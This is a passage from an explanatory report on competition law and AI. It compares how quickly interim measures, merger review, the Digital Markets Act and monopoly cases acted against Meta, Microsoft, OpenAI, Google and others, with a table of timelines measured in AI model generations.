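That earlier case also gave the Commission a useful precedent for using interim measures to prevent gradual harm as well as immediate threats, as Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?* explains. An AI assistant kept off WhatsApp may not fail right away, but it could permanently lose users.

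The International Center for Law & Economics' *Act First, Learn Later* objects that none of these authorities had yet shown that Meta's terms harmed competition. Chatbots can reach people through their own apps, and ChatGPT became popular without WhatsApp. A federal court in São Paulo suspended a daily fine that Brazil's authority had imposed on Meta in a similar case, so a fast order can also be quickly weakened in court. The best defence of the European order is that it is temporary. If the Commission is wrong, Meta will have carried its rivals' messages for a while and can then exclude them.

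### Merger review and rules made in advance

Merger review looks like a good match for AI because it happens before a deal closes. In the United States, companies generally have to notify officials of a large acquisition and then wait 30 days, a period officials can extend by asking for more information.

Many of the most important AI deals avoid merger review because they aren't formally acquisitions. Caffarra (2024) notes in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, another $1 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 without triggering a formal merger filing. Britain's competition authority began examining the partnership in December 2023. It took until March 2025 to decide that Microsoft hadn't gained control of OpenAI, so there was no merger to review.

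Caffarra also doubted that the European Union's Digital Markets Act would help much with AI. The act lists duties for large platforms in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm each time. For example, a company that runs a phone operating system has to let rivals' services use many of the same functions as its own services. But the Commission proposed the act in December 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the duties took effect for the first companies only in March 2024. They initially covered no cloud services. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to extend them to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

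Rules made in advance still take time to enforce. The European Commission began investigating Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024, the month the act's duties took effect, and fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025.

| Tool | Example | Time taken | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly case | Google search, complaint to remedy ruling | 4 years 10 months | 36 |
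| New rules | Digital Markets Act, proposal to first duties | 3 years 3 months | 24 |
| Merger inquiry | Microsoft and OpenAI in Britain | 15 months | 9 |
| Enforcing existing rules | Apple and Meta, investigation to fines | 13 months | 8 |
| EU interim measures | WhatsApp, investigation to order | 6 months | 4 |
| Italian interim measures | WhatsApp, start of procedure to order | About a month | Less than 1 |

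The table is somewhat biased toward interim measures, because they postpone the hardest questions. The Commission still has to decide whether Meta broke the law, and Meta can go to court afterwards. But the comparison shows that authorities can act within a few model generations when they already know the market and only want to keep it as it is.

### Current inquiries into AI

Turkey's competition authority also opened an investigation of WhatsApp in June 2026, in addition to the European one, and gave Meta a month to allow other assistants on WhatsApp. Italy closed its case that month and left the matter to the European Commission. In December 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI on unfair terms.

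American officials opened antitrust investigations of Nvidia and Microsoft in 2024. Berin and colleagues describe an October 2025 class action in which customers allege that Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI restricted the supply of computing power and raised the price of ChatGPT.

The FTC's investigation of AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices is a consumer protection matter. The FTC also enforces competition law, so the two kinds of investigation are easy to confuse. A finding that a laboratory had misled people about its safeguards wouldn't show that it had a monopoly, and the remedy would probably not help its competitors.

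Antitrust enforcement can still be useful in AI despite the speed of model releases, because contracts, default settings and control over access to users can outlast dozens of models. But that speed is a good reason not to base a case on one model's lead, or on a market that may have changed by trial. A slow case can still be worthwhile if the remedy opens up something rivals will need years later, while interim measures are better suited to keeping a channel to users open as the case proceeds.
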